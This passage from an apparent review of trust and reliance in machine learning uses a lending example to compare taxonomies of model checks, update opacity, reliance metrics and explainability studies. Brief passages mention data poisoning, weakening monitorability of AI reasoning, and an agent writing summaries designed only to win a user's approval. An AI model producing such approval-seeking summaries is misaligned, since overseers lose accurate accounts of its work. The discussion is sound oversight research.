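Much of the research focuses on whether algorithms solve their mathematical problems. Broderick and colleagues think this is because the question has a relatively objective answer. The question of whether the mathematical problem captures the real goal has no such answer. People can reasonably disagree, for example, about whether microcredit succeeds when it raises average profits or only when it benefits most borrowers.

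In a draft of the taxonomy, Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2021) suggested that this subjectivity may be why individual analyses seldom include checks on the choice of problem. The published version adds that such checks take extra work. In one example, 29 research teams analysed the same data to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams chose different predictors and statistical methods. Few lenders would pay for a comparison like this when building a loan model.

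Analysts also have reasons to prefer a standard problem to one that fits the goal better. They can use familiar tools, and nobody can accuse them of lacking objectivity. But precise checks on the standard problem can miss serious failures. One skin cancer detection model learned from the ink marks that doctors had made near suspicious lesions. Such a model could do well on images that experts had already marked and badly on the rest. Similarly, a vendor could show the lender a long list of successful tests, none of which checked whether first-year defaults were the right thing to predict.

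### Stages and technologies

Toreini and colleagues divide the process into stages by what happens to the data and the model. Developers collect data, prepare them and extract the features the model will use, then train the model, test it and apply it to new cases. Toreini and colleagues call this sequence a *chain of trust* because a fault at one stage can affect trust at the others. The sequence is also a cycle, since developers often retrain a model on new data.

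They match these stages to four classes of technology, which Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020), in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe in more detail:

- **Fairness** technologies detect, prevent or reduce discrimination. When collecting data, the lender could sample each group separately so that it has enough self-employed borrowers.
- **Explainability** technologies help people to understand a model's outputs, for instance by showing which features counted most against an applicant.
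- **Auditability** technologies let outsiders check or challenge a model. A record of where each piece of data came from, and how the lender altered it, would help a regulator to trace a bias to its source.
- **Safety and security** technologies keep a system working as intended despite accidents and attacks.

These classes cover problems that the four steps leave out. Suppose a dishonest broker adds invented borrowers to the lender's records, so that the model learns to rate people like his clients as safe. Toreini and colleagues discuss defences against this kind of tampering, while Broderick and colleagues set security aside. Toreini and colleagues also consider whether people agreed to the use of their data.

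The four steps, on the other hand, are better for detecting a badly chosen goal. A model that predicts first-year defaults could treat groups equally, produce explainable scores, pass an audit and resist attack, but still predict the wrong outcome. The four steps also separate a poor algorithm from a faulty program, while the chain of trust would put both under training.

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues propose a third scheme with five levels: the raw data, the processed data, the learning method, the particular model, and its evaluation together with users' expectations. They place each problem at the earliest level it affects, because faults accumulate from one level to the next. One of the 27 machine-learning users they surveyed had worked with Parkinson's patients who wore wrist sensors. If a patient cut grass, the model might count the movement as tremor. Under all three schemes, this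 would be a fault in the data, which a better algorithm could not fix.

None of the three says much about how a successful check affects anyone's trust, though Toreini and colleagues point out that cleaner data will raise users' trust only if users learn about the improvement. In *Trust in Clinical AI* (2022), Browne, Bakker and colleagues write that personal relationships matter too. They describe pathologists who would not trust a system unless its developers had trained it on the judgements of well-respected clinicians. They also quote the developers of Sepsis Watch, a hospital warning system, who concluded that trust in a technology comes from relationships, not from a technical feature.

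### Models without a fixed purpose

The taxonomy starts from one real-world goal, but a large general-purpose model can serve many. A lender might use the same language model to summarise bank statements, draft refusal letters and answer customers' questions. The company that trained the model could not have checked whether its data and measure of success suited each of these tasks, because it did not know what the tasks would be.

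The lender therefore has to carry out the first two steps itself. For summaries of bank statements, it would need to collect realistic statements and decide what makes a summary good, such as including every debt. A general ranking is a poor substitute because it can depend on unrelated tasks. The two choices that decided first place on Chatbot Arena were about answers to a question on Python packages and a request for C++ project ideas.

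The lender can do much less about the algorithm and the code. Broderick and colleagues note that only a handful of large companies have the computing resources to reproduce some modern analyses. If the developer also keeps the data and code private, outsiders could not reproduce the training even with enough computers. The lender can test what the model does, but may be unable to tell whether a failure came from the data, the algorithm or a bug.

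### Trust after an update

Developers also change models after customers have tested them. The same input may then produce a different output, and even expert users may be unable to say why. Hatherley named this problem *update opacity*, and Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss it in *Update Opacity*. Over months of use, a loan officer learns when to follow a model's score and when to question it. If the developers then retrain the model, her trust still reflects the old version. It may no longer be warranted, and she may not find out until borrowers start to default.

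Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a hospital system that recommends whether to treat stroke patients on site, transfer them or keep monitoring them. After a change to the hospital's scanners, the provider retrains the system, and its overall performance improves slightly. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and many borderline cases get a different recommendation. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps monitoring a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates.

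They argue that existing safeguards would miss a change like this. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system if an unforeseen change affects its compliance with the law or alters its intended purpose. Smaller changes, and those the provider planned and documented in advance, do not trigger one. Engineers monitor performance and track versions, but they design their reports for other engineers, not for doctors or loan officers. Telling users about every update would not work, because they would soon stop reading the notices.

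Ferrario and Hatherley instead propose a threshold. The provider lists the properties that matter and measures them when the system first goes into use and after each update. If the difference between the two sets of measurements exceeds the threshold, the provider must tell users what has changed, even though the system still meets its official standard.

Suppose 80% of the lender's applicants are salaried, and an update has these effects:

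| | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for salaried applicants | 90% | 93% | +3 points |
| Accuracy for self-employed applicants | 80% | 74% | −6 points |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 89.2% | +1.2 points |

If the lender measures the two groups separately and adds the sizes of the changes, the difference is 9 points. With a threshold of 5, officers would receive a warning. If it measures only overall accuracy, the difference is 1.2 points and no one is warned. The rule's usefulness therefore depends on the choice of measurements, which Ferrario and Hatherley leave each provider to justify. They have not yet tested how such warnings affect users.

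The rule also compares each version with the one first put into use, but an officer who has spent a year with the third version needs to know how the fourth differs from the third. Averages can hide changes that cancel out. If an update corrects the model on 50 files and makes it wrong on 50 others, its accuracy stays the same although 100 predictions have changed. The lender could catch this by running both versions on the same files and counting the predictions that differ.

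That comparison would also work for a general-purpose model, whose provider cannot list the properties that matter to every customer. The lender could keep a fixed set of old bank statements and have each new version summarise them before any officer uses it. This would reveal a new tendency to leave out debts, but not changes in how the model performs tasks the lender had not included.

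## How trust and reliance are measured and when they are appropriate

A researcher can find out whether loan officers still trust a model after an update by asking them or by watching whether they rely on it. Miller calls the trust people report *perceived trust*, and the trust they show by relying on a machine *demonstrated trust*. The two often differ, and the researcher can't determine from either one whether the officers should rely on the model.

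### Asking people and watching them

Questionnaires and interviews measure perceived trust. Perceived trust matters because someone who dislikes a tool may stop using it as soon as they can, but it predicts behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

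One reason is that people can follow advice they distrust, as Carla does because her bank requires it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, add that someone may trust an adviser in general and still think a particular recommendation is wrong.

Behaviour can also mislead. If an officer reads a file, decides to approve the loan and then sees that the model agrees, she has not relied on the model, but a log of final decisions would look the same as if she had. Miller describes a *trust fall game*, named after the exercise in which people fall backwards and count on others to catch them. Participants watch a machine work, then choose for each new problem whether to leave it to the machine or solve it themselves. Miller recommends hiding the machine's answers while participants choose, so that they don't pick the machine just because they agree with its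 answer.

Some published measures of trust confuse it with agreement. Schmidt and Biessmann's measure divides how much a person's answers reveal about the model's answers by how much they reveal about the correct ones. A result above 1 is supposed to mean too much trust, and a result below 1 too little. Miller objects that this measures agreement rather than trust. It also misjudges experts, because an expert who got every case right would score below 1 if the model was sometimes wrong, and so would appear to trust it too little.

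### When relying is worth the risk

Whether an officer should rely on a model depends on how likely it is to be right and on what she stands to gain or lose. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, sets out a rule that the sociologist Coleman proposed in 1990. Let *p* be the probability that the trustee does what the trustor expects, *G* the gain if it does, and *L* the loss if it does not. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss when

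*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

Adding *pL* to both sides gives *p*(*L* + *G*) > *L*, so the condition becomes

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

Coleman meant this as a rule for trusting, but it settles whether to act, so it works better as a rule for relying.

Suppose a repaid loan still earns the lender $1,000, but a default now costs it $9,000. The threshold is 9,000/10,000, or 0.9, so the officer should approve a loan based on the model's recommendation only if the chance of repayment is above 90%. Of all the applicants the model recommends, 92% repay, which is above the threshold, but only 84% repay among the fifth who are self-employed.

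| Applicants the model recommends | Share | Repay | Expected gain per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 80% | 94% | $400 |
| Self-employed | 20% | 84% | −$600 |
| All | 100% | 92% | $200 |

Following every recommendation earns an average of $200 per recommended applicant. Following only those for salaried applicants, and refusing the rest, earns $320. An officer who knows only the overall figure would reasonably follow every recommendation, but she would lose money on the self-employed.

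James criticises Coleman's rule for leaving out alternatives to trust, such as monitoring. Suppose the officer can investigate a file for $600 and the investigation always reveals who would default. For salaried applicants, she would then expect to make $340 per file (940 − 600), less than the $400 from relying on the model. For the self-employed, she would expect to make $240 (840 − 600), which is better than losing $600 by relying on the model or making nothing by refusing. She should therefore rely on the model for salaried applicants and check its recommendations for the self-employed.

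James also points out that the rule takes *p* as given. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) suggests how people might estimate it. In its model, they revise their estimate each time they see the system act, then compare the expected value of accepting its decision with that of not accepting it. An officer could estimate *p* this way for salaried applicants within months, but she might see too few self-employed applicants to tell 84% from 94%.

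### Calibrated models and calibrated trust

"Calibrated" can describe a model or a person's trust. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives each applicant in a large group a 90% chance of repaying a loan, about 90% of them repay. A person's trust is calibrated if it matches what the model can do.

A well-calibrated model and calibrated trust can each exist without the other. If a model gives applicants a 99% chance of repaying and only 92% of them repay, it is badly calibrated, but a loan officer who has learned to read "99%" as 92% still has calibrated trust in its recommendations. An officer who ignores a well-calibrated model's percentages and assumes it is always right does not have calibrated trust.

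Like average accuracy, overall calibration can hide differences between groups. If the model output 92% for every applicant it recommended, it would be perfectly calibrated overall but 8 points too high for the self-employed. A model that output 94% for salaried applicants and 84% for the self-employed would be equally well calibrated overall but more useful, because the officer could compare each group's figure with her 90% threshold.

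*Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) describes a precise version of calibrated trust, which it credits to Okamura. A person over-trusts a system if she overestimates its probability of success, and under-trusts it if she underestimates that probability. Most people's estimates will be slightly off, but in the loan case the error matters only when the estimate and the true value fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An officer who thinks that 97% of recommended salaried applicants repay, when 94% do, over-trusts the model but makes the right decision. An officer who thinks that 91% of recommended self-employed applicants repay, when 84% do, makes a costly mistake.

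Okamura detected over-trust from people's decisions in a drone simulator, and so could detect it only after it had affected several decisions. The intervention test for warranted trust cannot replace such a measure because it does not check whether trust is at the right level.

### Counting good and bad reliance

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Following wrong advice is *over-reliance*, and rejecting correct advice is *under-reliance*.

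Schemmer and colleagues narrow these definitions to exclude coincidences. In their design, participants answer a question, see the model's advice, and then answer again. Only the cases in which the first answer differs from the advice count, since only there can the researcher see whose judgement prevailed. Over-reliance then means giving up a right answer for the model's wrong one, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer when the model's is right. Two ratios summarise a person's behaviour:

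- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which she switches to the model's answer, out of those where she was wrong and the model was right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which she keeps her own answer, out of those where she was right and the model was wrong.

For example, a loan officer judges 100 old files with a model's advice. In 20 of them, she is wrong at first and the model is right. She switches to the model's answer in 15, so her relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 15/20 = 0.75. In another 10, she is right at first and the model is wrong. She keeps her answer in 4, so her relative self-reliance (RSR) is 4/10 = 0.40. She and the model agree from the start on the other 70 files, and both are right on 60 of them.

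RAIR and RSR need to be read together, because someone who follows more of both correct and incorrect advice will raise her RAIR and lower her RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this trade-off when explanations included examples.

For reliance to be appropriate, Schemmer and colleagues therefore also require that the person does better with the advice than either she or the model does alone. The officer would get 70 files right by herself, the model gets 80, and with its advice she gets 79. She corrected the model 4 times but rejected its correct advice 5 times, so she would have got one more file right by always following it.

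Participants in their own experiment also failed this test. The researchers asked 200 people to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, and chose reviews so that the model's advice was wrong half the time. Among those who saw the advice without explanations, the RAIR was 0.30 and the RSR was 0.72, and accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. People who trusted the model more were slightly more likely to accept its advice, both when it was correct and when it was wrong. Participants rated their trust only at the end, so following the advice may have raised their trust, rather than the reverse.

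The study's design may partly explain the low RAIR. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. An officer who sees the score as soon as she opens a file might follow it more often.

### Three names for the same decision

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. They found three rival views of what to count. Ten studies took the *traditional* view, comparing the final decision with the advice and ignoring what the person first thought. Another ten took the *appropriateness* view of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two took the *dominance* view and assessed whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

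The officer's 100 files show how far apart these views are.

| Officer at first | Model | Officer finally | Files | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
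| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

On the traditional view, she over-relied on the model in 16 of the 20 files it got wrong, or 80%. On Schemmer and colleagues' view, she did so in 6 of the 10 files where she was initially right and the model was wrong, or 60%. The formula for over-reliance that Raees and Papangelis print divides those 6 files by all 30 initial disagreements, which gives 20%. Three papers could therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

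The best measure depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know whether human review catches the model's mistakes can use the traditional figure, which shows that the officer let 16 of 20 mistakes through. A designer who wants to know how often the model's advice leads people to abandon correct decisions needs the 60% figure.

The 10 files that the officer and the model both got wrong are the hardest to classify. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) leaves out such cases because they do not clearly show reliance. But *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Without the model's advice, the officer might have reread some of the 10 files and found her own mistake.

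### Sensible decisions that turn out badly

All these counts depend on how each decision turned out, which conflicts with the threshold rule. An officer who approves 100 salaried applicants on the model's recommendation is right to do so, since 94% of such applicants repay. About six will default, and under the usual definition those six approvals would count as over-reliance.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that avoids this. A person's *reliance level* is the probability that she follows the model when the two disagree. She over-relies if her level is higher than that of a perfectly rational person with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower.

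The officer followed the model in 21 of 30 disagreements, or 70%. Whether that is too high depends on the information in the files. If nothing in them helps her tell the model's 20 correct recommendations from its 10 wrong ones, she should follow it every time and get 20 right, one more than she did. On this definition she under-relied, even though the usual count treats the six files where she followed wrong advice as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues report the same contradiction in published research. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little, but the researchers find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice.

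Now suppose the files do contain enough information to tell which recommendations are correct. A rational officer would follow exactly 20 of the 30, a level of 67%, and get all 30 right. The real officer's level is almost ideal, but she follows the model on the wrong files. Guo and colleagues split what she loses into two parts:

- **Reliance loss** comes from following the model too often or too seldom. A rational officer who had to follow it 21 times would get 29 right, so this part is 30 − 29 = 1 file.
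- **Discrimination loss** comes from following it in the wrong cases. This part is 29 − 19 = 10 files.

They then divide each part by the largest gain that combining person and model could bring over the better of the two alone, which here is 30 − 20 = 10 files. The results are 0.1 and 1.0. Urging this officer to trust the model less would achieve very little, because she needs help recognising which files it gets wrong.

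The same was true in an experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were, and suspected that over-reliance was lowering their performance. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study by Lai and Tan, whose task could not show much about how well people complement a model. The AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even a perfect combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone.

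This method requires estimating how well a rational person could have done, which is hard when every case is different. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper limit that treats each outcome as predictable from the details of the case, so it counts some bad luck as poor discrimination. They also made a more cautious estimate by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions held. A lender could do the same by grouping its files by type of employment.

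### Who takes part and what they have to lose

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly recruited online for small payments. Seven experiments used simulated AI. Novices who judge loan files for an hour may follow a model because they cannot recognize a good file, so their reliance ratios are weak evidence of how officers with ten years' experience would rely on it. Most of the studies also measured reliance in a single session, so they could not show how it changes as people learn how a model behaves.

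Among these studies, Raees and Papangelis count seven whose interventions improved appropriate reliance, five whose interventions worsened it and six with no clear effect. Making people think for themselves before accepting advice helped, as did second opinions. Difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the system made reliance less appropriate. Since the studies used different tasks and scored reliance differently, the totals are a poor guide to what would work in a setting such as a bank. How often people resist wrong advice also varies. Schemmer and colleagues' participants kept most of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, while those in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode wrong advice only about 38–40% of the time.

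Many researchers also ask about trust when participants have nothing at stake. Jacovi and colleagues make risk a condition of trust, so by their standard, volunteers who receive the same payment whatever they decide are not reporting trust.

To give participants in trust experiments a stake in the outcome, Miller proposes bonuses for good decisions, or games in which players can lose points. When Miller's team turned one experiment into a game, some participants set up a leaderboard, and people asked if they could play again without pay. Miller thinks such small stakes are enough to study trust, but warns against applying the results to decisions where far more is at risk.

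The size of the gain relative to the loss matters, as well as the amount at stake. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for every correct answer, so participants lost the same amount by calling a genuine review fake as by calling a fake one genuine. Their best strategy was to choose whichever answer was more likely, which means a threshold of 0.5. The lender's threshold is 0.9, so someone who did perfectly in such an experiment might still wrongly approve a loan with an 84% chance of repayment. Researchers could reproduce the lender's problem cheaply by adding 1 cent to a bonus for each repaid loan and deducting 9 cents for each default.

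Applicants are harder to study because they do not decide whether to follow the model. Miller suggests giving participants who play the applicant a bonus that depends on how another participant decides their case with a model's help. They would then have something to lose, but they could show trust through their actions only if the researcher also gave them a choice, such as whether the model or a human officer should assess them.

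## Understandability and trust

Between 2017 and 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) says the programme aimed to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA hoped that people who understood a model would trust it to the right degree. Experiments since then have often found that explanations make people more willing to accept a model's answers, including the wrong ones.

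### Four overlapping terms

The UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Interpretable machine learning* (2020) notes that people use the terms in this field inconsistently. One way to keep them apart is this:

- **Transparency** is how much of a model its owner lets people inspect. A lender that publishes its code and every number in its model has a transparent model, even if nobody can make sense of the numbers.
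- **Interpretability** is whether a model's form is simple enough to read. A table that gives points for ten factors is interpretable even if the lender keeps it secret.
- **Explainability** is whether some method can produce an account of what the model does. A *proxy model*, for example, is a simple model that imitates a complex one.
- **Understandability** is how well a particular person grasps the model or its output.

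Understandability varies from person to person, unlike transparency, interpretability and explainability, which depend on the model, its owner and the available tools. A points table may be clear to a loan officer but useless to an applicant who doesn't know what "credit utilisation" means.

Other writers also make interpretability depend on the audience. The Parliamentary Office defines it as the ability to present a system's decision-making in terms that humans can understand. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue that users' behaviour, not the modeller's intuition, should determine what is interpretable. Both uses of the term are close to understandability.

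### How a model works, why it gave a score, and when it fails

Suppose a lender's model is simple enough to print on a card. It starts every applicant at a 10% chance of default, then adds 3 percentage points for each payment they missed in the past two years and 7 points if their monthly income is irregular.

An officer who has read the card knows *how the model works*. He also knows *why* an applicant with two missed payments and an irregular income *scored* 10 + 6 + 7 = 23%. He can give her a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different decision. With a regular income she would have scored 16%, below the lender's threshold of 20%.

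People usually need separate tools to understand a complex model's overall behaviour (*global* explanations) and to understand a single output (*local* explanations).

The card does not show *when the model fails*. Perhaps self-employed people who score 23% default only 12% of the time, because an irregular income is normal for them. Only repayment records could reveal this, since a failure is a mismatch between the score and what happens. Carla, the officer who has repeatedly seen wrong scores for self-employed applicants, knows something about when her model fails without knowing how it works. An officer deciding whether to follow a score most needs to know when the model fails, and with most explanations she has to infer this.

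### From explanation to trust

Suppose the officer's screen now explains a refusal by pointing to the applicant's irregular income. For this to give him warranted intrinsic trust, or warranted distrust, the explanation must be faithful to the model, and he must understand it, compare it with what he would expect of a good model, and adjust his trust in the right direction.

An unfaithful explanation undermines any judgement based on it. A proxy model may attribute a decision to irregular income when the real model relied on the applicant's postcode, and the officer would then be judging reasoning the real model did not use. Similarly, a language model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how it reached an answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

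People also misread faithful explanations. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, review research in which users misjudged how much a factor had contributed, confused explanations of one decision with explanations of the whole model, or generalised too far from a complicated chart. In one of the studies they cite, people trusted numerical explanations too much, whether or not they had a background in AI. The Parliamentary Office warns that an oversimplified explanation can give users a false sense of understanding, which may lead them to rely on the system too much.

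The comparison fails if the officer has a poor idea of good lending, or if he skips it because the score agrees with his first impression. The last step, adjusting trust, should sometimes lower it. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and colleagues, who write that interpretable models "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them". In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) showed people how a system for detecting emotions worked. Some participants came to think it more accurate and others less, changes that an average could have hidden.

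Trust can also grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to this path. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a carbon footprint calculator. Participants appreciated the detailed account of its data and calculations, but the account had little effect on their experience or their intention to use the calculator. They trusted it largely because they believed that researchers had made it, rather than a for-profit company.

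### The average link between explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results dated 2017 to 2024. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Squaring 0.196 gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the link "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak on the scale they give, where 0.1 to 0.3 is weak.

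The narrow interval is for the average correlation and doesn't show how much the studies differed. About 78% of the variation in their results (a statistic called I²) came from differences between the studies rather than chance differences between samples. Atf and Lewis also report a variance of 0.009 between the studies' underlying correlations, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If those correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within 1.96 × 0.095 of the average, or between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. A lender that adds explanations to its own model could therefore see almost no link with trust or a fairly substantial one.

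The pooled studies also vary widely in topic and method. They include work on algorithmic bias, data governance and interface design, and 60 of the 90 measured trust by questionnaire, while the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. A correlation also does not show the direction of cause, because people who already trust a system may rate its explanations more favorably.

Even a strong correlation would not show whether the trust was warranted. Suppose researchers test two kinds of explanation on an accurate model and an inaccurate one, and people initially rate their trust in both models at 60 out of 100.

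| | Trust in the accurate model | Trust in the inaccurate model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Revealing explanation | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Merely persuasive explanation | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The revealing explanation works as it should, yet it has no correlation with trust across the two models. Trust correlates positively with the persuasive explanation, even though people learn nothing from it. An average correlation of 0.196 could come from either kind of explanation or from a mixture.

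A small study of loan decisions has the same difficulty. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, had people play a loan-approval game with advice from two models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Each participant received one type of explanation. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was:

- 2.98 with no explanation
- 3.51 with a list of the most important factors
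- 3.87 with a more detailed explanation in context
- 4.22 with an interactive explanation that participants could question

That is a large rise, but there were only 15 participants, so fewer than four on average saw each type of explanation, and all the ratings were self-reports. Sunny also gives a single average for each type, so readers cannot tell whether explanations widened the gap in trust between the good model and the bad one. Participants were more accepting of the less accurate model when they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it, which may be a reason for concern.

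### Three experiments that complicated the picture

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) describes an experiment suggesting that more information could reduce trust. The participants were 103 people on an online course who graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted each grade for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned learners to see only their final grade, the grade with an explanation of the adjustment, or the grade with the explanation and the raw grades behind it. The learners then answered four questions, and Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

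| What the learner saw | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, explanation and raw marks | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system much less than the others, except when they saw the explanation without the raw marks. Among learners whose grades were about as expected, the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. Kizilcec suggests that surprise makes people look for a justification, and that an explanation of a fair procedure provides one, while raw marks confuse people or turn their attention back to the bad result.

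The groups were small, and one of the four questions asked how well learners understood the grading, so the score partly measured understanding. The result is still relevant to lending, because an applicant who gets the loan she expected may never read the explanation. It is less clear that the lender should want the effect, because a paragraph about a fair procedure could soothe a refused applicant just as well if the procedure had treated her wrongly.

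Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied behaviour instead of stated trust. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first experiment, the model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and participants either could or could not see its formula. The predictions were identical in all four versions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

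People who saw the formula of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to notice and correct these mistakes than people who could not.

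The later experiments suggest that information overload was the cause. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. When participants saw a message warning that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The participants were members of the public, and in the first experiment they received a flat fee, so experienced loan officers with money at stake might do better. Even so, a lender might gain more by flagging unusual files than by showing officers every weight in its model.

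Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked whether explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions, but only when the AI was more accurate than both the person and the team. Bansal and colleagues used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's advice improved the team's performance, but adding explanations did not improve performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

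An example shows why the AI's accuracy matters so much. Suppose a person and the AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and an explanation raises the share of the AI's advice she accepts from 60% to 70%, both when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

| AI is right in | Her correct decisions when she accepts 60% | Her correct decisions when she accepts 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of the 100 cases | 30 + 20 = 50 | 35 + 15 = 50 |
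| 80 of the 100 cases | 48 + 8 = 56 | 56 + 6 = 62 |

In each sum, the first number is how many pieces of correct advice she accepted, and the second is how many pieces of wrong advice she rejected. With the better AI, the explanation seems to improve her judgement, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad. Telling her to follow the AI more often would have helped her just as much.

Explanations can do better than this if they help people judge a case for themselves. Lumbroso (2026) reports in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that a later study by Chen and colleagues found lists of influential factors had the effect Bansal's team described, whereas showing people similar examples improved their decisions. Truss and colleagues cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which factory inspectors saw a heatmap of the part of a circuit board that a model had flagged as faulty. The inspectors'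 detection of defects rose from 82% to 93%. Such a heatmap shows inspectors where to look, so they can check for themselves whether a component is missing.

### Explanations written by language models

Truss and colleagues tested whether it helps to have a language model explain technical charts in plain English. They showed 128 people explanatory charts for seven models, including one that predicted credit risk, with and without text by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People with the least experience of such charts gained most. In a statistical analysis, the gain in perceived understanding accounted for 0.24 points of the gain in trust, or nearly all of it.

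This result fits the path from explanation to trust, but the experiment tested very little of that path. Truss and colleagues did not check whether participants had understood the models, or compare trust in right and wrong predictions. They also instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention accuracy improvements where it could, and its text for the circuit-board model ended with the inspectors' improved results. Some of the added trust may have come from these reported improvements rather than from the explanations.

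Lumbroso summarises a 2025 study by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and others, in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether or not the answers were correct. People became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they had a source they could check or could notice an inconsistency in what the model had written.

A source helps only if people read it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which access to sources may have helped people identify incorrect answers, and other research in which citations raised trust even when they barely supported the answer. An officer who sees a footnote after "no outstanding debts" may feel reassured without opening the bank statement.

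Another idea is to have the model explain its uncertainty instead of justifying its verdict. *Show me the evidence* (2026) predicted that this would reduce over-reliance by drawing attention to possible inconsistencies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people saw a justification of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty or only a figure for its uncertainty. All of them could also open the documents the AI had used, and they overwhelmingly named these as the most useful information, whatever else they had seen and whether or not the AI was right. Those who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations more, and those who said they relied on it less were more likely to use the documents. This association doesn't show that the explanations caused the reliance.

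The effect of an explanation also depends on what else people can see. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactual explanations that give a single value with ones that give a range. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that an income of $45,000 would have changed its decision, or it might give a range of incomes. Only ranges made people rely on the AI significantly more than no explanation did. When the researchers hid important facts about the cases, this difference disappeared because people in every group relied on the AI most of the time, possibly because they had little other information.

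### Checking work delegated to an agent

An AI agent can make dozens of choices before anyone sees the result. Its user often gets a summary and can approve the result without understanding anything. Lumbroso calls approval a *rubber stamp* if the user would have given it regardless of the content. He argues that a summary can read like an explanation even when its only function is to win approval, and that readers couldn't tell this from its wording.

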